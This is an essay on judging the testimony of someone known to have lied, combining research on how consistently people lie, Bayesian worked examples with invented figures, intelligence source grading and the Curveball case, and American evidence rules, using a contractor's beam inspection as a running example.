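A correlation of 0.2 is easy to overinterpret or underinterpret. If one person in ten cheats on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.2 means that 28 per cent of the people who cheat on one test will cheat on the other, compared with 8 per cent of those who don't. People who cheat on one test are therefore three and a half times as likely as the rest to cheat on the other, but nearly three-quarters of them won't. If half of all people cheat on each test, the figures are 60 and 40 per cent.

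Evidence from several occasions is much better than evidence from one. If ten tests all correlate 0.2 with one another, people's totals on them should correlate about 0.7 with their totals on ten more tests of the same sort, but only about 0.38 with their results on any single new test. A listener can therefore use a long record to judge fairly well how honest someone is overall, but it is only a moderate guide to whether a particular statement is honest.

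Research suggests that people differ greatly in how often they lie. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked about 1,000 American adults how many times they had lied in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, but 59.9 per cent reported no lies, and 5.3 per cent of the sample accounted for half of all the lies reported. An obvious weakness is that the survey relied on people's own reports of their lying. However, Serota and Levine (2014), who found a similar group of prolific liars in Britain, cite other research in which such reports correlated with separate measures of lying.

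The American figures also show that it matters how a lie was discovered. About 400 people in the survey had told at least one lie, and the 53 heaviest liars made up 13 per cent of them. Learning only that someone lied yesterday is therefore rather weak evidence that they are a prolific liar. But if every lie was equally likely to be discovered, there is about an even chance that a discovered lie was told by one of those 53 people.

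A one-day survey can't show whether someone who lied a lot that day usually does. Levine, Docan-Morgan and Serota (2021), in *Unpacking variation in lie prevalence*, therefore followed 632 people for 91 days and collected 116,366 lies. About three-quarters of the participants consistently told few lies. According to UAB News (2021), published by Levine's university, about 6 per cent averaged more than six lies a day. People did lie more on some days than others, but bad days alone didn't explain the prolific liars. Almost 90 per cent of the lies were little white lies, though, so telling many lies doesn't alone show that someone would tell a serious one, such as signing a false inspection report.

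### Cheating in similar situations

*Cheat, cheat, repeat* (Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues, 2024) provides the best recent evidence on whether the same people keep lying. The researchers gave 1,916 people three chances to cheat, up to three years apart. Each time, participants could earn a reward by giving a certain answer, and the researchers could not tell whether any one person's answer was true. The tasks varied, as did the size of the reward and its type (money or escape from tedious work).

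A simpler example with coin tosses shows how researchers can measure how consistently people lie without catching anyone. Suppose 100 people each toss a coin in private and 70 report a win. About 50 should have won, so about 20 of the 50 losers lied, which suggests that 40 per cent of people lie when they lose. Now suppose they all play three times. If the same 40 people lie whenever they lose, about 48 people will report three wins. If instead everyone has a 40 per cent chance of lying each time they lose, only about 34 will.

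Thielmann and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model and found strong consistency in most cases. In an interview for the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025), Thielmann says their results differ from older findings because earlier researchers compared very different situations, whereas her team kept the structure the same. She also warns against generalising too freely from one situation to another.

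A much smaller study measured individual lies directly. Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024), in *How often do you cheat?*, asked 63 students, mostly of sport science, to report their own results on a throwing task, a strength test, and a task of spotting differences between pictures. Half of the picture pairs had no differences. The students' dishonesty was relatively stable across the three tasks, although in all three they reported their own scores for money in the same laboratory.

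Other experiments suggest why a record of dishonesty might predict later dishonesty well in one case and badly in another. Markowitz (2021) gave 114 people a chance to cheat, in a situation that either encouraged or discouraged it. Personality and situation both predicted who cheated, but the effect of personality differed between the situations, and data from a further 5,757 people supported this. So it would be a mistake to give each speaker a fixed dishonesty score and just raise it slightly when they are tempted to lie.

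People also choose some of their situations. If the contractor arranged to open the ceiling alone, on a day when the owner was away, the owner may learn something from that choice that the temptation alone would not reveal.

The order and spacing of lies may matter too. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (Reeck, 2025) found in six experiments that repeated transgressions can turn into continuous dishonesty, and that this happens more easily when the change is gradual. Four false reports in the past month are therefore more worrying than four over thirty years, if people checked the speaker's reports about as often in both periods.

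All these experiments involve small rewards and little or no risk of punishment, so we can't infer from them how often a person who cheats for a few euros would lie about a safety inspection or under oath. But they do give a listener good reason to compare the two situations in detail.

The comparison looks bad for the contractor. The topic is much the same, because both statements report what he found on an inspection, and the audience is a paying client both times. The stakes for other people are higher with the beam, which might make him more careful, but he stands to gain something similar by lying, since he avoids a dirty job and keeps the client happy. He is unlikely to get caught in either case, because few clients climb onto roofs or reopen ceilings. If his known lie had instead been telling his sister that he liked her wedding dress, it would have differed on all these points, and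 the owner could ignore it.

Almost any two situations are alike in some way, so an owner who dislikes the contractor can always find a resemblance. It helps to ask what made the earlier lie attractive and whether the same thing is present now. With both the roof and the beam, the contractor could skip an unpleasant inspection without anyone knowing, which is a more useful similarity than the fact that both involved buildings.

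### How weak the prediction can be

In American federal courts, judges must let lawyers tell the jury about certain convictions of a witness for crimes that involved a dishonest act or false statement. The rule assumes that this past dishonesty bears strongly on whether the witness is telling the truth now. *The Liar's Mark* (Schupack, 2021) argues that this premise is weak as a matter of probability.

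Part of the argument is that jurors can overreact to relevant evidence so strongly that their estimates get worse. For example, a juror might reasonably think there is a 50 per cent chance that the defendant stole a bicycle. Evidence of bad character ought to raise that to 60 per cent, but the juror goes to 90. The estimate is now 30 points too high, whereas it would have been 10 points too low without the evidence.

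Schupack also doubts that a conviction adds much to what jurors already know about a witness's motives. The legal scholar Richard Uviller held that nearly everyone decides whether to lie on the stand by considering how much they need the lie to be believed and how safely they can get away with it. Another legal scholar, Richard Friedman, imagined a man on trial for robbery who had been convicted of forgery the year before. The forgery would matter only if jurors first thought he probably wouldn't lie about the robbery even if he had committed it, and then changed their minds when they learned of the forgery. Friedman thought hardly any reasonable juror would think this way.

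Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 95 in 100 guilty robbers would deny the crime in court, and 98 in 100 of those who had also committed forgery. Innocent people would deny it too, so the denial is very weak evidence of innocence even before the jury hears about the forgery, and only slightly weaker afterwards. Now take a bystander who has nothing to gain from lying about the colour of a traffic light. Suppose 1 in 100 ordinary bystanders would make up an answer, and 5 in 100 of those with a fraud conviction. The conviction makes an invented answer five times as likely, but the bystander's word is still good evidence.

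Finally, the rule assumes that people have a stable character for honesty. Schupack cites situationism, the view that people's behaviour depends heavily on their circumstances, and adds that many of its opponents would not infer much from one dishonest act either. Schupack claims only that situationism is a leading theory and contradicts the rule's assumption, not that it is true. The experiments by Thielmann and colleagues have since weakened this objection, but only for situations with a similar structure, and forging a document and testifying under oath are less alike than two coin tosses.

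Schupack acknowledges that even severe critics of the law on past convictions usually want to keep the part about dishonesty, because it seems obvious that proven liars are less trustworthy. These critics can reply that a weak predictor still has some value. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.2, 28 per cent of past cheats cheated on the other test, compared with 8 per cent of everyone else, and it would be odd to treat those as the same risk. In the bicycle example, too, the evidence should move the juror by 10 points.

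I think the reply works for a listener who can keep the adjustment small, which takes discipline as well as arithmetic, but it doesn't answer Friedman. When anyone in the speaker's position would lie, the speaker's record adds almost nothing, and the listener should already have been looking for other evidence. The record is most useful when the speaker has some reason to lie but many people in the same position would still tell the truth. The contractor's inspection is such a case, because plenty of contractors would have opened the ceiling and reported what they found.

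### Speakers who save up their credibility

A speaker may also tell the truth to make a later lie believable. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analyses a listener who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The speaker can show reliability only through actions, and so becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. This gives an enemy a reason to behave like a friend for a while, and then use the listener's trust to deceive them when enough is at stake.

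Suppose a listener will consult a hostile adviser on ten small matters and then on one large one. A successful lie is worth 1 to the adviser on a small matter and 50 on the large one, and after any lie the listener will never believe him again. He gets 1 if he lies at the start, but 50 if he tells the truth ten times and then lies. Even if the relationship has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each small matter, waiting is worth about 17 on average.

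The listener in this example hears ten true statements and no false ones, just as they would from a friend. Those truths are evidence of friendship only to the extent that an enemy would have lied about some of the same matters, and this enemy had no reason to. Averaging the record afterwards doesn't help either, because one lie in eleven statements gives a risk of about 9 per cent, when the actual risk was close to zero on small matters and close to certain on the large one.

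In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) had participants send and receive messages over several periods, with one key period that counted for much more than the others. About a quarter of the time, hostile senders told the truth until the key period and then lied. This tactic earned more than the others the researchers observed, and most receivers were not cautious in the key period if they had seen no earlier lie.

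In some versions of the experiment, one sender in five was benevolent, so 100 senders would include 20 friends and 80 enemies. If a quarter of the enemies saved their lie for the key period, 20 enemies would also reach it with no known lies. A receiver would then have only an even chance of hearing the truth in that period from a sender with no known lies.

A few petty lies on a speaker's record are, if anything, a sign that he isn't an enemy saving his credibility for one big lie, because such an enemy has good reason to avoid small ones. He may still be dishonest in the ordinary way. Whether or not a speaker has told petty lies, the owner should ask whether he has ever told the truth against his own interest. If the contractor once lost a large repair contract by telling a client that a beam was sound, that is better evidence of his honesty than a hundred accurate invoices.

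### Sources that mislead only in some ways

Many sources mislead often but keep to certain limits. In *Bounded Distrust* (2022), Scott Alexander imagines a liberal who distrusts Fox News and sees it report a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium, with live footage of people running. Alexander, who describes himself as such a liberal, would believe the report because he thinks Fox is biased but does not invent shootings. A biased outlet can cross some lines and draw only a few more complaints, while crossing others would cause a giant scandal. A listener who knows where those lines are can still learn a great deal from the outlet.

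Alexander's example from the other side of American politics is a Washington Post article which suggested that Abraham Lincoln was friends with Karl Marx and admired his theories. Its evidence that Lincoln read Marx was that he read a newspaper that published Marx. Alexander finds the article badly misleading, though most of its statements were literally true. He still thinks a conservative who noticed this could trust the paper's report that the 2020 election was not rigged. Hardly anyone scrutinised the Marx article, while every major institution scrutinised the election, and election experts said directly that it was fair.

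Alexander applies this to experts too. He thinks academics sometimes punish colleagues for unwelcome findings but are much less likely to sign a plain statement they know is false, so readers can learn from what they avoid saying. He jokes that people in the Soviet Union knew they would starve when the government announced a "good" harvest rather than a "glorious" one. He admits that reading sources this way is a difficult skill, and that people who lack it may be safer trusting nobody than trusting everybody.

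Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, accepts the central idea but disagrees about how much trust it now supports. In *On Bounded Distrust* (2022), he argues that the lines that news outlets won't cross have moved: the old rules mostly held in 1995, but by 2022 outlets faced milder consequences for breaking them. He also denies that everybody knows where the lines are. He isn't sure himself, and he notes that people who feel certain often disagree.

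Mowshowitz adds that a source may once tell a kind of lie it normally avoids if the prize is big enough. He calls this the "One Time", after poker players' joke about the one hand on which they ask to be lucky. The source then resembles Sobel's enemy, who exploits a reputation for honesty. A record of never having lied about this sort of thing is therefore least reassuring when the stakes are unusually high.

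Sometimes we have to rely on someone else to tell us what a speaker would and wouldn't lie about. A friend who says "they would never lie about that" may be right, naive, or on the speaker's side, so we have to assess the friend's assurance as we would any other testimony.

These objections limit bounded distrust without refuting it, and Mowshowitz would believe the report from Yankee Stadium too. His reasons are more useful than a general sense of what Fox would or wouldn't do. The report states specific physical facts. If it were false, people would soon find out, and the embarrassment would outweigh any gain. The story doesn't serve the network's interests, there is live footage, and Fox doesn't usually tell this kind of lie. If the network would welcome the story and there were no footage, his confidence would drop to about 95 per cent.

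By these standards, the owner has weak grounds for believing the contractor's figure of 9 millimetres. It describes a specific physical fact, but the closed ceiling will hide an error for years, the figure suits the contractor, and he has already reported on a place he never visited. Suppose he also says that the maker's name is stamped on the beam end that sticks out above the warehouse door. The owner can reasonably believe that before looking up, since the contractor would gain almost nothing from a lie that anyone standing in the doorway could expose.

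## Working out the discount and adding other evidence

Even after establishing that a speaker once lied in similar circumstances, a listener still has to decide how much doubt that justifies. This is hard to judge by feel because the answer depends on several quantities at once. A calculation, using only invented figures, shows which quantities matter most.

### From one proven lie to the next statement

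Imagine 1,000 speakers in situations where they could gain by lying. 100 are habitual liars, who lie in 40 per cent of such situations, and the other 900 lie in 2 per cent. Real people don't divide so neatly, but the surveys of lying did find that a small minority tells a large share of the lies.

If each speaker has one opportunity to lie, 40 of the habitual liars and 18 of the others will lie. Suppose somebody catches all 58. A listener who knows only that the speaker is one of the 58 should put the chance that he is a habitual liar at 40 in 58, or about 69 per cent, up from 10 per cent before learning of the lie.

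If the same 58 people have a second opportunity to lie, about 16 of the 40 habitual liars will lie again, and fewer than one of the other 18 will. That is about 28 per cent of the group, compared with about 6 per cent of the original 1,000. A speaker with one proven lie is therefore nearly five times as likely to lie as someone from the original group, but will still probably tell the truth.

Suppose he now makes a claim that he would profit from having people believe. If he is sincere, he makes it 95 per cent of the time when it is true and 5 per cent of the time when it is false, since sincere people make mistakes. If he has decided to lie, he makes it whatever the facts are. ("Lie" is a little loose here, because such a speaker will sometimes happen to say something true.) If *d* is the chance that he has decided to lie, the likelihood ratio of his assertion is:

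LR = [0.95 × (1 − d) + d] ÷ [0.05 × (1 − d) + d]

The top half of the ratio is the chance that the speaker makes the claim if it is true, and the bottom half is the chance that he makes it if it is false. For a speaker with no known record, *d* is 0.058 and the ratio is 0.953 ÷ 0.105, or about 9. After the proven lie, *d* is 0.282 and the ratio is 0.964 ÷ 0.318, or about 3. Nearly all of the change is in the bottom half, because he is now three times as likely to make the claim when it is false and about as likely as before to make it when it is true.

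The ratio is easiest to apply to odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds (D'Agostini, 2010, *A defense of Columbo*). A claim that starts at even odds, or 50 per cent, rises to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, if the speaker with no record of lying makes it, and to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, if the known liar does. The liar's record lowers the result by 15 percentage points, but the listener should still be more confident in the claim than before the liar spoke.

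The loss of confidence looks smaller when the claim was already likely. If 80 per cent of beams are sound, the listener ends up about 97 per cent confident on the stranger's word and 92 per cent on the liar's. But the chance that the beam is bad matters more to someone about to load the floor, and that is about 3 per cent with the stranger and 8 per cent with the liar.

The formula is a special case of one in Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*. They work out how likely a report is if the source is reliable and how likely it is if the source is unreliable, then average the two, giving each the weight of its own probability:

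P(report | claim true) = P(report | true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

The listener does the same for the case where the claim is false, and divides the first result by the second.

As Hahn and colleagues point out, a partly reliable source can therefore move belief only so far, however strong the evidence it reports. Suppose the known liar's knowledge of steel improves until he is never wrong when he is sincere. The ratio rises only from 3.0 to 3.5, and belief from 75 to 78 per cent. A better gauge gains the owner almost nothing, because most of the remaining doubt is about whether the contractor will report what it shows.

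### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

In the next table, one assumption changes at a time. Belief starts at 50 per cent in every row, and the figures in each pair are from before and after the listener learns of the speaker's record.

| Assumption | Chance of a lie now | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6% → 28% | 9.1 → 3.0 | 90% → 75% |
| Only 1% of speakers are habitual liars | 2% → 8% | 13.1 → 7.4 | 93% → 88% |
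| Ordinary speakers lie 10% of the time | 13% → 19% | 5.5 → 4.1 | 85% → 80% |
| Habitual liars lie 90% of the time | 11% → 75% | 6.3 → 1.3 | 86% → 56% |
| Two proven lies in two checks | 6% → 39% | 9.1 → 2.3 | 90% → 70% |
| One proven lie and five checked truths | 6% → 8% | 9.1 → 7.5 | 90% → 88% |

The third row describes a situation so tempting that ordinary people often lie too. The listener should have been fairly wary of everyone from the start, so learning of the speaker's lie takes only about four points off. The fourth row, where the proven lie identifies someone who nearly always lies when they stand to gain, has the largest drop. A second lie, in the fifth row, causes a much smaller drop than the first, because the listener already thought the speaker was probably a habitual liar. In this model the chance of another lie never rises above 40 per cent, however many the speaker has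 told, but that limit comes from an assumption about habitual liars.

In the last row, five checked truths nearly cancel the lie, but only if the speaker told them when lying would have been just as useful. Five accurate invoices from a contractor whose client audits every invoice do not count, and neither do five truths from an enemy who is trying to build credibility for a later lie.

Nobody knows these inputs precisely. When people say they can't put a number on a belief, D'Agostini suggests offering them an imaginary choice of bets. Would the owner rather win a prize if the contractor is lying about the beam, or if a ball drawn from a box of 100 balls, 28 of them white, is white? If the owner prefers the bet on the lie, 28 per cent is too low. D'Agostini also recommends varying an uncertain input across its whole believable range to see whether the conclusion changes. If the owner won't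 build on a beam that is less than 99 per cent likely to be sound, every row of the table leads to the same decision, so the owner should pay for another measurement rather than argue about which row is right.

### Assertions that carry no weight, and some that count against themselves

If the speaker is certain to make the claim whatever the facts are, *d* is 1 and both halves of the formula equal 1. Belief then stays the same, as it did with the contractor who passed every beam.

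A speaker's word counts against a claim only if he is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. Hahn and colleagues state this condition, then give the example of inferring the opposite of what someone says because we believe he is a liar. But that belief isn't enough to justify the inference, because most liars say whatever suits them, which is sometimes the truth.

*The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two ways of modelling an unreliable source. In the model of the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, an unreliable source's reports are effectively random, so they provide no evidence. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere also allow for an "anti-reliable" source, whose reports tend to be false. If a systematic liar tells you that your destination is to the left,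 that is evidence that it is to the right.

Such a liar would be as good a guide as an honest person, at least where the road forks in two. If there were five roads, "left" would only rule out one of them. He would also have to know the way and want to mislead you every single time, so a listener should want specific evidence before treating a liar's word as a sign of the opposite. (The participants in an experiment by Collins and colleagues needed less persuading, and believed a claim less after an unreliable source had made it.)

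In a more realistic case, a shop assistant reassures the owner, without being asked, that the till balanced. Suppose the assistant does this on 5 in 100 evenings when the till did balance and on 30 in 100 when money is missing. The likelihood ratio for a balanced till is then one sixth, so an owner who was 90 per cent sure that the till balanced should be only 60 per cent sure after hearing the remark. The owner can learn these rates only by comparing past remarks with past shortages, not from knowing that the assistant once lied about being ill.

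A statement against the speaker's own interest works the other way. Suppose the contractor will lose the flooring job if the beam is bad, and he says that it is bad. Had he decided to lie, he would have said it was sound. Only a sincere contractor would say what he said, so the formula becomes:

LR = [0.95 × (1 − d)] ÷ [0.05 × (1 − d)] = 19

The *d* cancels out, so on these assumptions an admission from a proven liar should count exactly as much as one from anybody else, and it is a mistake to ignore it because of the speaker's record.

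But the listener has to be right about what is in the speaker's interest. If the contractor also sells replacement beams, he profits from answering "bad", and his record counts in full. People also admit small faults so that they will be believed about large ones, and some take the blame to protect a friend. The speaker's record matters little if a liar in the same position would have said something else.

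### What a claim reveals about the speaker

So far the listener has decided how much to trust the speaker before hearing the claim. But the claim itself is also evidence about the speaker. If a stranger at a bus stop says that the Earth is flat, you think less of the stranger rather than coming to believe the claim.

Bovens and Hartmann's model shows how hearing a claim can make you trust the speaker less but believe the claim more. Suppose that a claim has a 30 per cent chance of being true, and that half of 1,000 strangers are reliable and always report the truth, while the other half toss a coin to decide whether to assert it. On average, 150 of the reliable strangers and 250 of the coin-tossers will assert the claim. Only 150 of these 400 people are reliable, so hearing the claim lowers the chance that the speaker is reliable from 50 per cent to about 38. The claim is true for all 150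 reliable speakers and for 75 of the coin-tossers, which is 225 of the 400, so its probability rises from 30 per cent to about 56.

If the claim had been 90 per cent likely to begin with, making it would have raised the speaker's credibility from 50 per cent to about 64 per cent.

This way of judging speakers is reasonable, but it depends on the listener's own opinions being reasonable. A listener with badly mistaken views will trust honest people less for contradicting them and trust anyone who agrees. Collins and colleagues worry about the effect on politics. If the supporters of two parties come to regard each other as anti-reliable, each side takes the other's evidence as support for its own view, and their views can move apart very fast. A listener who starts to distrust someone should therefore check whether the distrust comes from an established lie or only from hearing something unwelcome.

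The philosopher Robert Fogelin uses improbable stories to defend Hume's argument about miracles. He imagines Henry, who says he ran into Woody Allen in a bookshop, sat next to Desmond Tutu on a plane, and got stuck in a lift with Cindy Crawford. Each story is believable on its own, but as Henry adds more, his friends stop believing any of them. Fogelin concludes that when a report is improbable enough, the listener should reject it and reconsider whether to trust the witness, and that this applies to reports of miracles too.

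McGrew works through the numbers in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* (2012) and finds that this isn't why Henry loses his audience. She gives each meeting a 1 per cent chance of having happened and Henry a 1 per cent chance of being an extravagant liar. She assumes he tells the story of a meeting 80 per cent of the time if it happened or if he is such a liar, and never otherwise.

Among 10,000 Henrys, about 100 would be liars and about 100 would have met Woody Allen, with one man in both groups, so 199 of them could tell the story. When Henry tells it, the chance that he met Allen rises from 1 per cent to just over 50 per cent, and so does the chance that he is a liar. His story rules out the possibility that he is honest and never met Allen, which was by far the most likely before he spoke.

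Then he tells the story about Desmond Tutu. Only about one of the 9,900 honest Henrys has met both men, but all 100 liars can tell both stories. The chance that he is a liar rises to about 99 per cent, and the chance that he met Allen drops back to about 2 per cent. After a third story, the chance that he met Allen is barely above the original 1 per cent. McGrew says that Henry's stories have by now become background noise. They no longer make any meeting more likely, but they don't make it less likely than it would be for anyone else, since even Henry may meet a celebrity.

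Each of Henry's stories supports only the meeting it describes, but they all support the suspicion that he is a liar. McGrew concludes that his case can't show that we should dismiss a single report of one astonishing event, because such a report doesn't have this structure. In her lottery comparison, a man who wins three separate 100-ticket lotteries gives more reason to suspect cheating than a man who wins a single lottery of a million tickets. The chance of winning fairly is the same in both cases, but somebody has to win the big lottery.

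I think this is a good reply to Fogelin, though it doesn't make many miracles believable. An event can still be very improbable after one report, as McGrew accepts. How much the report raises the probability depends on how likely people are to say such things when they aren't true.

McGrew's later paper, *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (2025), separates two kinds of improbable report. Some reports are improbable only because they are so specific. If a newspaper prints that ticket 4,817 won a lottery of 10,000 tickets, that ticket had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning, yet nobody trusts the newspaper less for printing it. A reporter inventing a winner would have no special reason to pick 4,817. If 90 per cent of reporters are honest, the reader should be about 90 per cent sure that 4,817 won.

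The result is different if a man says that his own ticket won. Among 100,000 ticket-holders in ten such lotteries, there are ten winners, about nine of them honest. If 10,000 of the ticket-holders are liars and only one in ten of those falsely claims to have won, there will be about 1,000 false claims, and roughly 1 per cent of all the claims will be true. Both reports were equally improbable beforehand, but a liar would choose to say that he had won. When a speaker has lied before, the listener should ask whether this is the sort of thing he would make up.

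### Corroboration and where it comes from

Evidence corroborates a speaker's claim when it supports the claim without depending on the speaker's word. In the main example, the known liar's assertion raised the odds of the claim from even to 3 to 1. Suppose a second source, who has never spoken to the first, also says the claim is true, and this source's word has a likelihood ratio of 5. The odds become 15 to 1, or about 94 per cent, which is higher than the 90 per cent that a single speaker with no record of lying would have given. If the second source instead says the claim is false, and this is equally strong evidence against it, the odds fall to 3 to 5, or about 38 per cent.

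The listener may multiply the two ratios only if the sources are independent. D'Agostini's condition is that if the listener already knew whether the claim was true or false, learning what the first source said should not change how likely they think the second is to say the same.

The condition fails if one source copies the other. If the second source is the contractor's apprentice, and he got his 9 millimetres from the contractor's notebook, he would have said "9 millimetres" whatever the state of the beam. Given what the contractor said, the apprentice's agreement has a ratio of 1, so the probability of the claim stays at 75 per cent. An engineer who redoes the calculation from the contractor's measurement doesn't corroborate the measurement either.

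Often the listener doesn't know whether the second source copied the first. Suppose there is an even chance that he did. If he worked alone, he would assert the claim 75 per cent of the time when it is true and 15 per cent of the time when it is false, a ratio of 5. If he copied, he would be certain to assert it whether it was true or false. Averaging the two possibilities gives 87.5 per cent and 57.5 per cent, a ratio of about 1.5, which brings the probability of the claim to about 82 per cent. An even chance of copying thus removes nearly two-thirds of the gain an independent source would have given, because someone who copies always agrees, and so agreement is itself a reason to suspect copying.

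Independent agreement can also repair a speaker's reputation. McGrew shows that when a witness has lost credibility by making an improbable report, another witness's agreement can "give back" some of it. In the coin-tossing model, after one stranger made the 30 per cent claim, the chance that he was reliable had fallen from 50 per cent to 38. If a second, independent stranger makes the same claim, its probability rises from 56 per cent to 79, and the chance that the first stranger is reliable recovers to 53. A third independent stranger making the claim raises these figures to 92 and 61. The first stranger regains credibility without saying anything new, because the others' agreement makes his report less surprising.

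Sources can lack independence even if they never discuss the matter. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) gives the example of several doctors who reach the same diagnosis and who all took the same poor medical course. None of them copied, but whatever makes one unreliable probably affects the others. In the coin-tossing model, suppose the first two strangers trained together, so that either both are reliable or neither is. Their agreement then raises the probability of the claim to 68 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for one stranger and 79 per cent for two unconnected ones.

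A listener should therefore trace each piece of corroboration to its source. Repeating the rival's story about the roof report, for example, did not make it stronger evidence.

### Grading the source and the report separately

Intelligence officers make such judgements every day, often about informants who have lied to them. Many use the Admiralty Code, a grading system widely used in defence and security since the 1940s, according to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025). NATO's system is of this type. An officer gives the source a letter from A to F for reliability and the information a number from 1 to 6 for credibility. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) describes how the officer then combines the two into one grade, such as B2.

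Each letter is based on the source's history. In the version that *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces, an A source has been completely reliable, and a B source has given valid information most of the time. C and D sources have also given valid information before, but the officer has doubts about C sources and significant doubts about D sources. An E source lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competency, and has a history of invalid information. An F source has no history to judge.

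E, the grade for a proven liar, is worse than F, even though F comes last. F is for a new source, who may be excellent. In the main example, an officer who treated an F source as an E would use a ratio of 3 when the right one was 9.

The letters have another weakness for judging lies: they combine honesty and competence in one grade. An honest informant with poor eyesight and an informant with good eyesight who sells made-up reports could both be graded D. A single letter also can't show that a source tells the truth about troop movements but lies about his own importance.

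Officers use the numbers to grade information against what else is known. Under the rules that Dragos quotes, an item gets a 5, "improbable", if it positively contradicts earlier information or conflicts markedly with the target's established behaviour. It gets a 6 if there is nothing to compare it with. The rules also require officers to consider the source's reliability and the information's credibility separately, so a usually reliable source who reports something improbable should get a B5.

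In practice, officers seldom grade a source's reliability and the information's credibility independently. In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace found that officers tend not to give mismatched grades, such as high reliability with low credibility. Miron, Patten and Halpin reported in 1978 that officers may use the source's reliability to judge whether the information is credible, but not the other way round. Most items are reportedly graded B2, perhaps because that grade sounds favourable without committing the officer to much.

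The rule of independence is consistent with the flat-Earth example, where the claim was a reason to doubt the speaker, if the officer records the separate judgements first and lets them affect each other only once, at the end. Otherwise, two people may each apply the same discount. Suppose a source's past lies should reduce the ratio for his report from 9 to 3. An officer who distrusts him marks down the information as well as the source. An analyst then sees the poor letter and divides by three again, which leaves a ratio of 1. The probability of the claim should have risen from 50 per cent to 75, but it stays at 50, even though both steps seemed reasonable at the time.

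### A fabricator whose report came back

All this assumes that whoever uses the information knows about the source's record. In a joint estimate in October 2002, the American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. In earlier estimates they had said only that it could have them. They changed their judgment largely because of an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile factories for making biological agents. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on what he said, but wouldn't give the Americans direct access to him. Three other people had each supplied one report about mobile facilities, and analysts took these as corroboration.

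One of the three came to the Americans through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories to evade inspectors. Soon after his first debriefing in February 2002, the CIA's operations branch and a foreign intelligence service judged him a fabricator. In May the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon agency that handled him, issued a notice saying so.

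However, the agency did not recall his report or attach the notice to it electronically. Anyone who came across the report had to remember the notice and recognise that the report was his, which wasn't always obvious from the text. By July analysts were using it again. It contributed to the October estimate and to the February 2003 speech in which Secretary of State Colin Powell made the case against Iraq at the United Nations. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to prepare the speech, but he later said he hadn't realised the information came from that source, and nobody told Powell about the notice.

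This report was only one cause of the failure. The CIA's post-war investigations found that sources connected with the exile group had a negligible effect on the overall assessments. Curveball, another fabricator, had far more influence. He claimed to have been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed he was out of Iraq at the time. The CIA withdrew his reporting in 2004. Another of the three corroborating sources had taken back his story in October 2003.

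A bad report may be easy to overlook among several because removing it barely changes the result. Suppose an analyst gives Curveball and each of the other three sources a modest likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplied together, these ratios turn even odds into 81 to 1, or about 99 per cent. If the analyst remembers the notice and removes the known fabricator, the odds are still 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent, and the conclusion seems to hold. But if each of the four would have told the same story whatever Iraq was doing, each ratio is 1, and their reports together leave the odds even.

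The investigators found no sign that the exile group had directed Curveball. But two fabricators who have never met can still agree if each can guess what the listener wants to hear, so the lack of a link between them is not enough to make their agreement strong evidence. The CIA thought Curveball probably wanted permanent asylum, a motive he would have had whether or not the factories existed.

Analysts were also more inclined to believe him because his story fit what they already thought. They had underestimated Iraq's weapons before the 1991 war, and they found his descriptions plausible when they compared them with earlier intelligence. It was reasonable to trust him somewhat more for that. But the plausibility of his story did not prove that he had been where he said he was. Defense HUMINT could have tried to find out, but it saw its job as only passing on information and left the checking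 to the analysts.

Defense HUMINT has since changed its procedure and now reissues a fabricator's reports with the warning or recall notice attached. The warehouse owner can do the same. If the owner writes "9 mm" in the building's maintenance file, the same line should name the contractor and mention the false roof report, because the next person to open the file won't have heard about either.

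## What courts admit about a witness's past lies and how it is to be weighed

The warehouse owner can consider anything they hear about the contractor, but jurors hear only the evidence a judge admits. Before jurors can decide how much an earlier lie matters, the judge has to decide whether they should hear about it. American federal judges make that decision under the Federal Rules of Evidence. About 35 states follow those rules fully or largely, according to Northeastern Law Magazine's *In My Opinion*.

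Suppose the rusted beam gives way and injures a worker, who sues the owner. The contractor testifies for the owner that he opened the ceiling and measured 9 millimetres. The collapse destroyed the spot he says he measured, so nobody can check. The worker's lawyer has heard about the false roof report and wants the jury to hear about it.

### Why courts usually exclude character evidence

Federal Rule of Evidence 404 bars lawyers from using a person's character to prove that they acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. If a worker sues a building's owner over a beam, the worker's lawyer can't use the owner's reputation for carelessness to prove that the owner was careless about that beam. A prosecutor likewise can't use one burglary to prove another if the only link is that the accused is the sort of person who burgles houses. But the prosecutor may use the first burglary to prove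 something narrower, such as that the accused stole a key during it and used that key in the second.

In Michelson v. United States (1948), a case about a man accused of bribing a tax agent, Justice Robert Jackson explained that judges exclude character evidence because it "is said to weigh too much with the jury", not because it is irrelevant. Jurors may overestimate how well character predicts behaviour, like the juror in Schupack's bicycle example. They may also convict a man with a bad record because they feel he deserves punishment, even when they aren't sure he committed this crime. This second problem can arise even if jurors estimate the probability of guilt correctly.

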